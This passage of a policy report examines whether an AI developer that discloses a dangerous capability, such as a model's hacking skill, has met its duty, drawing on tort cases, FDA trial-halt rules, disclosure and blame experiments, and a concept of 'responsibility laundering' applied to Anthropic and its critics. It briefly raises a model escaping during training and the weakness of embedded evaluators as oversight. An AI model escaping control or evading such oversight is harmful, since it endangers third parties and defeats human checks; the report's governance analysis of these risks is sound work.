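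After a drug company issues its warning, the doctor and the patient can still keep the drug from doing harm. A testing institute without legal powers can't do that with a hacking model, and neither can a hospital patient. A cloud company that decides which of its customers may use the model would be a closer equivalent to the doctor.

Even a powerful go-between takes over only the duty to warn. The manufacturer remains responsible for the design, though the Restatement's standard for drugs is lenient. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients.

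### When the whole duty passes to someone else

Section 452 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers a broader transfer of responsibility. Under subsection (1), a person who carelessly creates a danger normally remains liable even if a second person fails to prevent the harm. Under subsection (2), the first person is no longer liable if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the second "because of lapse of time or otherwise". According to a comment, no comprehensive rule can settle when this happens, but courts should consider, among other things, the size of the danger, the second person's position and knowledge, and how likely that person is to take proper care.

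South Dakota's Supreme Court found such a shift in *Braun v. New Hope Township et al.* (Zinter, 2002), a case about a road sign. Floods had washed out a road, and the township had put a "ROAD CLOSED" sign in the middle of it. A farm worker pulled the sign out to get a wide machine past and broke its post. He and a farmer later propped it against some rocks, and the farmer promised to come back and fix it but forgot. When he returned a few days later, two township board members had already put the sign back up, at the side of the road and lower than before. About three weeks later, Larry Braun drove past it into the washout and was severely injured.

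The court held that the farmer and the worker's employer were no longer liable because state law already required the township to guard damaged roads, the township had stepped in, and some time had passed. Once the sign was back up, the earlier carelessness was no longer creating the danger. Justice Sabers (2002) dissented in *Braun v. New Hope Township*. He thought three weeks was too short to end the farmer's and employer's responsibility as a matter of law and would have left the question to a jury.

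Whether anyone had reported the missing sign made no difference. The duty moved because a body with legal responsibility took over the task and the people who caused the problem had stopped adding to it. The agency in the hospital example might have had the same kind of responsibility, but it never started the work, and the developer released the model anyway.

A warning without such a takeover is much weaker protection, as Justice Fleming explained for a California appeal court in *Balido v. Improved Machinery, Inc.* (1972). Improved Machinery had designed a plastics press with inadequate safety devices. It later told the factory that owned the press, in person and in two letters, that the machine fell short of state safety standards, and offered better devices for $500. The factory did nothing, and in 1965 the press closed on Juana Balido's hand. She lost three fingers and part of a fourth.

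The trial judge had ruled that the factory's neglect ended the manufacturer's liability. The appeal court sent the question back for a jury, because a manufacturer might reasonably have foreseen that the owner of a second-hand press would ignore the letters and refuse to pay. Fleming contrasted an older case in which Ford had gone beyond a warning and offered to fit a safety catch on defective cars for free. One owner refused, and the court held that his refusal ended Ford's liability.

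The dissenting judge, Lynn Compton, objected that this would discourage warnings. A manufacturer may prefer to stay silent if a warning leaves it just as exposed to liability. That's a serious concern for AI as well. But under the court's ruling, a jury could still decide that the manufacturer had done everything reasonable, and the letters would be its best evidence.

Compton's argument also rested on the manufacturer's lack of control. The manufacturer couldn't enter the factory and take the press away, so he thought it had taken the only significant step open to it. A developer would have so little control only after releasing a model's weights. In *Hymon v. Blaw Knox Company*, Judge Troutman (1981) included the two sides' relative ability to fix a defect among the considerations for shifting a duty. That consideration counts heavily against a developer whose model still runs only on its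 own servers.

### Drug trials require a report and a halt

The company that runs a US drug trial, known as the sponsor, must report unexpected dangers and has a separate duty to stop the trial if they are bad enough. Both duties apply before the drug goes on sale.

Section 312.32 of the federal drug regulations requires a sponsor to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and every participating investigator about any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. A reaction is "unexpected" if the document listing the drug's known risks doesn't list it, or doesn't list it at that severity. The sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of deciding that the reaction qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of first receiving the information.

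Section 312.56 (eCFR, *Review of ongoing investigations*) says when a sponsor must stop. If it determines that its drug presents an "unreasonable and significant risk" to volunteers, it must end the trials that present that risk as soon as possible, and within five working days of deciding that they should end.

A hypothetical trial of a new blood-pressure drug shows how the two duties fit together. The drug has no known effect on the liver.

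| Day | What happens | What the sponsor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | A hospital tells the sponsor that a volunteer has life-threatening liver failure | Assess whether the drug may be the cause |
| 2 | The sponsor concludes that it may be | Notify the FDA by day 7; send the full report to the FDA and all investigators by day 17 |
| 9 | A second hospital reports severe liver damage | Report the new case and reassess the trial |
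| 14 (Monday) | The sponsor decides that the risk is unreasonable and significant | End the trial by day 21 at the latest |

When it ends the trial, the sponsor must also notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part. It must account for the remaining stocks of the drug and send the FDA a full report of what it did.

The sponsor may continue the trial between days 2 and 14, so the regulations don't require a halt after every surprise. The sponsor must report a reasonable suspicion, but it must halt the trial only if it judges the risk both significant and unreasonable. Two cases of liver failure might make the risk unreasonable for a blood-pressure drug that barely improves on existing ones, but not for a drug that treats an otherwise fatal cancer. Once the sponsor has judged the risk significant and unreasonable, further reporting would not entitle it to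 continue.

The five-day limit starts only when the sponsor decides, and a sponsor with a lot of money at stake may be slow to do so. The earlier report partly makes up for this weakness, because the FDA knows about the first case by day 7 and can suspend a trial with an order called a clinical hold. It can also end a trial, though according to the eCFR it generally tries a hold or informal talks first. The AI reporting laws of California and New York don't connect a report to any power like this.

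Sponsors can transfer duties to a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others. Section 312.52, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, requires the transfer to be in writing. If sponsors transfer only some duties, the document must describe each one, and they keep any it leaves out. A developer that claimed to have transferred a duty to an agency by emailing it a report would not meet this requirement, because the agency would have signed nothing.

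### What carries over to AI

Product law already protects some people who never chose the product, such as Balido, who didn't buy the press, and Webb, who didn't buy the asbestos. Fleming reasoned that if a notice on a machine doesn't free its manufacturer from liability to the worker who can read it, neither does a letter to the owner, which the worker may never see. The same reasoning would cover a hospital patient who never sees a developer's report.

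The difference with AI is that the harm usually comes from a criminal misusing the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, reasonably well suited to many ordinary harms from AI products. It is much more sceptical about using tort law to govern frontier model development, where proposals have focused on making developers pay when customers misuse a model against third parties. Older cases do offer those victims an argument. Even Compton's dissent accepts that a later wrongdoer's act doesn't excuse the first wrongdoer if the likelihood of such an act is what made the original conduct negligent. That could cover a developer whose own report predicted the attack, but only if a court found the release negligent.

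To decide that, the court would need some idea of what a careful developer does. The jury in Martinez's case could compare two kinds of wire. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a Cruise driverless car, arguing that a safer post-collision routine was feasible and that leaving it out was a design defect. A newly discovered hacking skill is harder to judge, because competitors may have no proven safeguard against it. If the skill is a by-product of the model's programming ability, removing it might also ruin the model for ordinary work, and Texas courts don't require a manufacturer to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe.

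Developers' best legal argument for disclosure is that, under comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough if no safer design is reasonably available. But a filter on dangerous requests or a release limited to defenders may count as a safer design, and Anthropic and others have used both. Under a Texas statute, safer designs also include those that were feasible through "reasonably achievable scientific knowledge" when the product left the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer could build a good filter in two months but releases the model today with a warning. A patient's lawyer could argue that the filter was reasonably achievable and that the developer chose not to wait for it. The developer would answer that the filter didn't exist on the day of release. If the patient won, product law would in effect require a short pause on release, though that reading is untested for AI.

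A developer can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals would also have continued. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Such boats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. If so, a safety policy that calls for a halt at a certain threshold could help a court decide what a careful developer would have done, even in a case against a developer that never adopted such a policy.

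*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and design claims work badly when the harm runs through an opaque algorithm and nobody can identify a human error. It considers strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without any proof of fault, a viable alternative. Under that rule, neither a warning nor a pause would excuse a developer whose model caused an injury. The developer would have a reason to pause whenever pausing cost less than the harm it expected to prevent, provided it could afford to pay for that harm. No company could pay for the largest disasters, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the US cap on nuclear companies' liability limits what the companies pay but not the damage.

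Product law fits internal use worst, because it applies to companies that sell or distribute something. If a model escapes during training, there is no buyer, doctor or other intermediary to warn. Victims could still sue for ordinary negligence. Kierans and colleagues draw an analogy to nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate. Similarly, a developer would be liable for harm that thieves caused with poorly secured weights, even if it had never released the model.

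Drug trials are the better precedent for a duty to stop before release, but they differ from AI development in important ways. Unlike trial volunteers, the people at risk from an escaped model have not agreed to take part, which if anything strengthens the case for stopping. Ending a trial, however, removes the danger completely, since no competitor is about to give the same volunteers the same drug. A sponsor also knows who its volunteers are and which ethics boards protect them. Lawmakers who copied section 312.56 for AI would have to decide whose risk counts when nobody has enrolled, and who must be told that training has stopped.

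## Experiments on disclosure, delegation and blame

In the court cases, a warning was at worst not enough, but some experiments suggest that it can make things worse, because people who have disclosed a problem may feel freer to take advantage of it. Others suggest that people who pass an unpleasant decision to someone else escape much of the blame, even when the other person had little choice. If both effects are real, developers may find reporting a surprising capability and carrying on more attractive than the safety benefits justify. The experiments are small, though, and some well-known results in this field have not held up.

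### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, which Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes in detail. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely and then suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators paired with these conflicted advisers saw a note disclosing the conflict, and the rest did not.

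Conflicted advisers suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict was not disclosed, and $7.10 above them when a note disclosed it. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69. Their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a difference just short of statistical significance.

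Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers exaggerated by $31,351 without disclosure and by $51,562 with it. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000, but estimators discounted it by only about $14,000 more. Estimators who were told of the conflict earned over a third less per house than those who were not.

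*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for why advisers exaggerate after disclosure. They may be counteracting the scepticism they expect, which the paper calls strategic exaggeration, or they may feel entitled to mislead people who have been warned, which is a form of moral licensing. According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, though a smaller group held back for fear of losing all credibility. In a separate study, participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. This shows what people are willing to excuse, but doesn't directly show why the advisers exaggerated.

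A developer's risk report is partly advice of this kind, since the developer uses it to argue for going ahead and stands to make money if officials agree. Its staff might make that case more confidently than the evidence warrants because they have been open about the dangers. But the advisers in these experiments disclosed how they were paid, while a developer that reports a model's hacking skill discloses the danger itself. None of these studies tested whether people take more risks after disclosing a danger.

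### Pressure on the recipient

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers told participants which of two dice to roll for a prize. One die was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers would win something only if the participant picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die without disclosing their interest, 52% of participants followed the advice. When they disclosed it, 81% of participants followed the advice, although they trusted it less. These participants felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no. The researchers think this was partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt.

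Participants felt less pressure when the disclosure came privately from an outside source, when they chose out of the adviser's sight, and when they had a cooling-off period before choosing. An official who meets a developer's staff about a model they want to release next week may feel similar pressure. If so, she would decide better with a written report, some time alone with it, and a second account from someone outside the company. A professional regulator is probably harder to embarrass than a volunteer choosing dice, but she may have to work with the same company for years, which could add to the pressure.

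### How reliable moral licensing is

The broader theory of moral licensing is that people who have done something good then allow themselves to behave worse. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, randomly selected published studies of it and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they compared, 73% had originally shown licensing. Only 8% did in the replications, while 20% showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour. The typical original study was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size the replications found.

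All of these replications took place online, which may matter. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, estimated an effect of about half a standard deviation in people who thought someone was watching and none in people who didn't, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If that is right, licensing has more to do with looking good to others than with a private sense of credit, and a company that publishes its safety findings has an audience.

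These studies mostly concern good deeds, such as people who recall helping someone and then give less to charity. Their poor record casts doubt on moral licensing as the explanation for the coin-jar result, but not necessarily on the result itself, because strategic exaggeration could also produce it. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) replicated the result with a different task in *Nothing to Declare*. They showed 97 people in Pittsburgh nine dots from a grid of 900 and asked them to estimate how many of the 900 were filled. Each person had an adviser who knew the answer and earned more if the estimate was too high. The advisers overstated the number by an average of 29 dots without disclosure and 92 with it.

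### When disclosure improves conduct

Sah and Loewenstein then changed the experiment to let advisers turn down the conflicted payment and earn money for accurate estimates instead. Of the advisers who wouldn't have to disclose their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who would. Disclosure reduced the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of people who estimated correctly from 14% to 35%. It helped because advisers could avoid having anything embarrassing to disclose, and most of those who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason.

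In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict of interest without disclosure and 16% accepted it when disclosure was compulsory. When disclosure was voluntary, 23% accepted it, not significantly more than when it was compulsory. But the people they advised knew when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outsiders usually can't tell when a developer is keeping quiet about an unreleased model, so voluntary disclosure probably puts less pressure on developers than it did on these advisers.

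A developer can do the equivalent of turning down the conflict. If it knows it will have to report a dangerous skill, it can first build safeguards or hold the model back, so that it has something better to report. But it may also be tempted to avoid finding out whether the model has such a skill. Cain warns that people sometimes go to considerable expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule. An AI company could do this by skipping a test or defining a threshold narrowly. A reporting duty is therefore more likely to improve conduct if developers must also look for dangerous skills.

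Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure. A diner can understand a letter grade at a glance and walk to another restaurant, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

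Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the most important result, the 20% fall in hospital admissions, did not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions were likely to fall anyway. They fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California.

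This doesn't show that the grades failed. In an earlier version of their critique, Ho and colleagues reported that improved methods could not reliably detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions. Their objection also doesn't undermine the evidence that customers changed their behaviour. The higher inspection scores are less convincing, since inspectors can become more generous when a grade matters more. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, notes that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. These problems arose with outside inspectors, whereas AI developers largely inspect themselves.

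People who are free to respond to a disclosure also need to know how. The coin-jar estimators could ignore the advice but had no good way to tell how much to subtract. In another study in Cain's thesis, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference to their answers. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had honest advice to compare it with, but only if they received both at once, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

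Disclosure therefore seems to work best when the audience knows how to respond and is able to. Cain expects it to help experienced recipients, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, more than ordinary home buyers or patients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more pessimistic. They acknowledge that feedback, sanctions or norms reduced the harmful effects in some experiments, but argue that favourable results often depend on making it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make advice worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

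### Handing over an unfair decision

The evidence on shifting blame comes from games in which players can pay to punish one another. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player, the dictator, could give all four players five points each, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose between the same two divisions. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to get only one point could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

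In the main version, with 144 participants, dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, the dictator lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, since 17% of dictators delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when someone could. Delegating was the most profitable choice. The pattern held in a ten-round version, where delegation became more common over time.

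The second player had to decide, but she could choose the fair division, and about 60% of those who received the decision did so. It was therefore reasonable to blame her more than the dictator. The researchers favor the explanation that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's action raised the chance of the unfair result. By that measure, an agency with no power to stop a release would deserve little blame for an attack, because its inaction wouldn't change the risk the developer had created.

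However, other studies show that blame can shift even when the second person has no such power. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a 2011 experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could take money from an intermediary instead of refusing to share with a recipient directly. If the dictator took all of it, the intermediary had nothing to give, yet an observer punished the dictator less than for keeping the money openly. The observer could punish only the dictator, so the experiment shows that the dictator was blamed less, but not that the intermediary was blamed more. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that blame did shift to the intermediary. Their intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but people punished her more, and the dictator less, than when the dictator chose directly.

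| Experiment | What the second party could decide | Effect on punishment of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, main version | Whether the result was fair | Fell from 4.27 points to 1.31 |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, with a die | Nothing, since the die decided | Fell from 4.64 points to 2.98 |
| Coffman | Nothing, if the dictator took all the money | Fell |
| Oexl and Grossman | Which of two unfair results to choose | Fell |
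| Garofalo and Rott | How to announce the decision | Rose |

The last row, from Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, is the exception. In their experiment, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair division. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the message.

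Delegation therefore reduces blame most when the other party could have prevented the harm, but it can reduce blame somewhat even when they couldn't. This makes public blame an unreliable guide to who had a duty to prevent the harm. If a developer sends a report to a testing institute that has no power to act, it might escape some of the blame it deserves after an attack by pointing to the institute's involvement.

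None of these dictators told someone about an unfair choice and then made it anyway, which is what a developer does if it reports a capability and still releases the model. Only a regulator that can block the release resembles Bartling and Fischbacher's second player. But that player earned four extra points by being unfair, whereas a regulator normally gains nothing from a dangerous release, so people may judge the regulator's mistakes more kindly.

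### From small games to frontier AI

Most participants in these experiments were anonymous individuals playing for a few dollars. A company has more at stake, but it also has lawyers, directors and a long-term reputation to protect. Cain reviews studies in which groups cooperated less than individuals and made less generous offers in bargaining games, and he infers that groups of advisers may also become more self-interested. This is plausible for companies, but the disclosure experiments did not test it.

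Researchers could test how people would judge a developer that warned beforehand by showing them the hospital example and varying what the developer did. The developer would tell nobody, tell an agency that could not block the release, tell an agency that could, or pause. The attack would be equally bad in every version. Participants would divide the blame and set a fine for each party. The experiment would measure only the blame people assign, but it would show whether they distinguish between informing an agency and letting it decide.

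The punishment games also show a problem with relying on blame to deter rare disasters. A dictator who delegated lost 1.31 points if the second player was unfair but only 0.24 if she was fair, although he had made the same choice in both cases. Suppose that 100 developers each report a dangerous capability and release the model anyway, and that each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, one release would cause a catastrophe, and the other 99 developers would face almost no blame for taking the same reckless gamble.

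## When disclosure is responsibility laundering

A developer that reports a danger and continues development may escape some of the blame if people assume that whoever received the report was then in charge. The developer may also encourage that assumption. Responsibility laundering means making a duty one still has look as if it has passed to someone else. It is wrong apart from any danger the model poses, because it leads people who want an explanation to ask the wrong party.

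### Agency laundering

The closest developed concept is agency laundering, which comes from philosophers who study automated decisions. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine a university department head who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to abolish it herself but would rather not face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows will abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

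They call this agency laundering, after the criminals who mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. By their definition, someone launders her agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that another process, person or organisation helps cause what happens.
3. She states or implies that this other party has a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
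4. She thereby obscures how much she caused herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for things she is responsible for.

Rubel and colleagues think that being responsible for something means owing other people one's reasons, so the core of the wrong is the failure to give them. A head who sincerely believed in departmental democracy could appoint the same committee and foresee the same vote without laundering responsibility, because she would only have to explain why she set up the committee. Even if the dishonest head were right to abolish the subject, she would still wrong her colleagues by keeping them from asking why she did it.

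One of their real cases concerns Facebook. In 2017 ProPublica reporters used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at users in the category "Jew hater". The system suggested more categories to enlarge the audience, and Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. The company explained that algorithms had created the category from users' profiles, and its chief operating officer said it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues don't doubt her. But Facebook had chosen to build the system, run it with little human oversight and profit from it, and its explanation of the algorithm didn't account for those choices.

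When a developer says nobody trained its model to hack, that may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the company continued development once it knew the model could.

Such a developer might appeal to what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. He argued in 2004 that some learning machines behave in ways nobody can predict or control, so nobody is responsible for the harm they do. One of his examples is a toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues reply that the toy's behaviour only partly explains the injury, because somebody also designed, marketed and sold it, perhaps without testing whether it could knock a toddler over. Laundering differs from a responsibility gap because somebody is responsible but their responsibility is hidden.

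They leave open whether real gaps exist, but add that a manufacturer launders its agency if it blames the injury on the machine's opacity. That seems too broad, since a manufacturer that couldn't have known about the danger would be hiding nothing. The disagreement matters little once a developer has discovered and written up a capability, because it can no longer claim that the danger was unknowable.

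### A test for disclosure

This report extends Rubel and colleagues' idea to warnings, which they do not discuss. In their account, those who launder responsibility deflect it onto a technology or a process. A developer that discloses a surprising capability and continues development may instead deflect responsibility onto the audience it has informed.

This requires one change to their definition. The department head's committee really did vote, so it helped cause the result. An agency that cannot block a release contributes nothing to the decision and only looks as if it might have. Five questions can help to show whether a disclosure creates that false appearance:

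1. Does the developer still have the power to prevent the harm?
2. Does the recipient lack that power?
3. Does the developer know that the recipient lacks it?
4. Does the developer present disclosure as having met its duty?
5. Does the developer help or hinder giving the recipient the power?

If the developer can no longer do anything, or the recipient can do everything necessary, there may be no remaining duty to disguise. A developer that wrongly believes the recipient can act has made a mistake, though a careless one if a phone call would have corrected it. Rubel and colleagues likewise count both what someone knew and what she could reasonably have found out. A developer that openly says the duty is still its own isn't laundering responsibility, though it may be behaving recklessly.

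The hardest question to answer is how a company presents its disclosure, because it can imply that it has met its duty without saying so. Its staff may also believe that it has. If openness makes them feel entitled to carry on, as moral licensing theory would predict, they could mislead the public without meaning to. One useful sign is whether the company tries to help recipients gain the power to act. A developer that sincerely regrets telling people who can't act has an obvious reason to want them able to act next time, while one that benefits from their weakness has a reason to preserve it.

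### Three disclosures

The test gives different answers for METR's 2023 clause, the Mythos Preview briefings and a risk report that justifies going ahead.

| Question | METR's clause | Mythos briefings | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer still prevent the harm? | Yes, its own share | Yes, from its own model | Yes, from its own models |
| Does the recipient lack that power? | State authorities do; the board does not | Officials mostly do; defenders can protect some systems | The public does; the board does not |
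| Does the developer know? | Yes | Yes, about officials' legal powers | Yes |
| Does it present disclosure as enough? | No | Not for release; less clear for further development | Partly |
| Does it help give the recipient power? | Yes, by campaigning for regulation | Yes, for defenders | It must describe its efforts |

A company that used METR's clause would have to announce that its own scaling was no longer safe, so it could hardly pretend that the danger was someone else's responsibility. The clause could still permit a disaster, but everyone would know who had chosen to take the risk. Anthropic's milder version, which it dropped in February 2026, would have made blame easier to avoid, because a company can acknowledge the overall risk from AI in a way that spreads responsibility across the whole industry.

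Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview from general release rather than leaving that decision to the people it briefed, and it gave defenders money and access as well as a warning. Its continued internal use of the model and training of the next one are harder to judge. Readers who heard about the briefings and the partners could easily have concluded that Anthropic had dealt with the danger, although none of those partners had any say over either activity. However, the company expressed alarm in its system card about where the industry was heading, which makes it less likely that it was trying to reassure people.

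Risk reports are a harder case. Rubel and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a computer program's estimate that Loomis was likely to reoffend. The judge also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct and history, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because those reasons supported it independently. If he had written only that he agreed with the program, he would have laundered his agency. A developer whose risk report explains why it thinks the benefits justify the danger does roughly what the judge did, because it presents the decision as its own and gives reasons that others can challenge.

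But the explanation has to be complete enough for readers to challenge. The public version of Anthropic's August report left out some of the company's own doubts about the pace of automated research. Anthropic therefore failed to account for itself adequately, even if it never suggested that its duty had passed to its readers. Because the company introduced these reports when it dropped its commitment to pause, readers may also see publication as a substitute for pausing. Of the three disclosures, this one comes closest to laundering, but Anthropic openly explained the exchange, which a company trying to launder responsibility would have had good reason to hide.

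### Whether developers help the recipient gain power

A company's lobbying shows whether it wants the people it warns to have the power to stop it. Anthropic supported the reporting laws in California and New York, neither of which lets the state stop a model. In June 2026 it went further and proposed a federal regulator that could block dangerous releases.

Then in October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats it as a reworked FRONTIER Act, with some provisions tougher than the original's and others softer. Mowshowitz wasn't sure it would be better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

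Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language because policymakers had asked for that. He said it left out some things the company wanted, partly because the company's ideas about slowing development were too new (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz answers that legislators learn what a company is asking for from the first bill it circulates, and that an opening offer with so much missing is a bad sign.

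A federal bill that overrides state laws would take power from the states that receive disclosures and give it to a federal regulator. The states would lose little immediate control, but they could no longer go further, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025. Whether such a bill helps overall depends on how strong the federal regulator is and how willing it is to act.

OpenAI's record on this point is also partly favourable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that OpenAI had helped word a petition in which staff at several labs asked for government help. But talking to officials gives them no legal authority, and outsiders can't tell how hard either company pushed in private.

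In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lobbying for restraint is somewhat better evidence of sincerity when it puts the company at risk, though a reputation for safety also attracts customers and staff.

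### The critics

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, attacked that reputation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it organised and published on November 18, 2026. The statement contends that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

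Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that the sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories included people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want it stopped. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher whose account of responsibility Rubel and colleagues use in their own, also signed.

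The Center made three more specific charges, set out in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026): that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If the charge about investors is accurate, Anthropic used the same capability as both a warning and a sales pitch. This gives it a reason to issue warnings that is unrelated to protecting anyone, though the warning could still be true. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less fair, since the company announced the February change and gave its reasons.

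The signatories object that Anthropic's warnings earn it trust. This isn't quite an accusation of responsibility laundering, which means using a warning to make someone else look responsible. Earning trust can still have the same effect if people who trust a company stop asking it to justify continuing development. So far, Anthropic's warnings seem to have led people to ask for that justification at least as often as they have stopped them from asking.

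Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is more concerned with who should be in control. It responds to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares.

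Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would have neither advantage. Either Anthropic and its funders would have to pay the evaluator as much as Anthropic's own staff, whose salaries start at around $400,000 by Karpf's reckoning, or the evaluator would earn far less than the staff and eventually apply to join them. He expects the relationship between Anthropic and its evaluators to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

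By the test above, such an evaluator is well informed but has no power to stop anything. Better information would still be valuable, particularly to a regulator who could use it. But if Anthropic pointed to the evaluators as proof that someone was keeping it in check, it would be claiming they have authority that they don't.

### Anthropic's replies

Amodei had answered much of this before the statement appeared. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way between not building the technology, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave authoritarian governments in control of it, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. He adds that Anthropic has kept informing the public about the risks even when accused of hype or of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

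He also explains why a company that has warned of danger for years called for a slower pace only in 2026. Earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and he explicitly says it doesn't mean halting training.

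Karpf is only partly right to accuse Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at the other leading companies, and acknowledges that some coordination needs government support. But he doesn't propose waiting for it, so for now Anthropic sets the terms on which outsiders examine the company.

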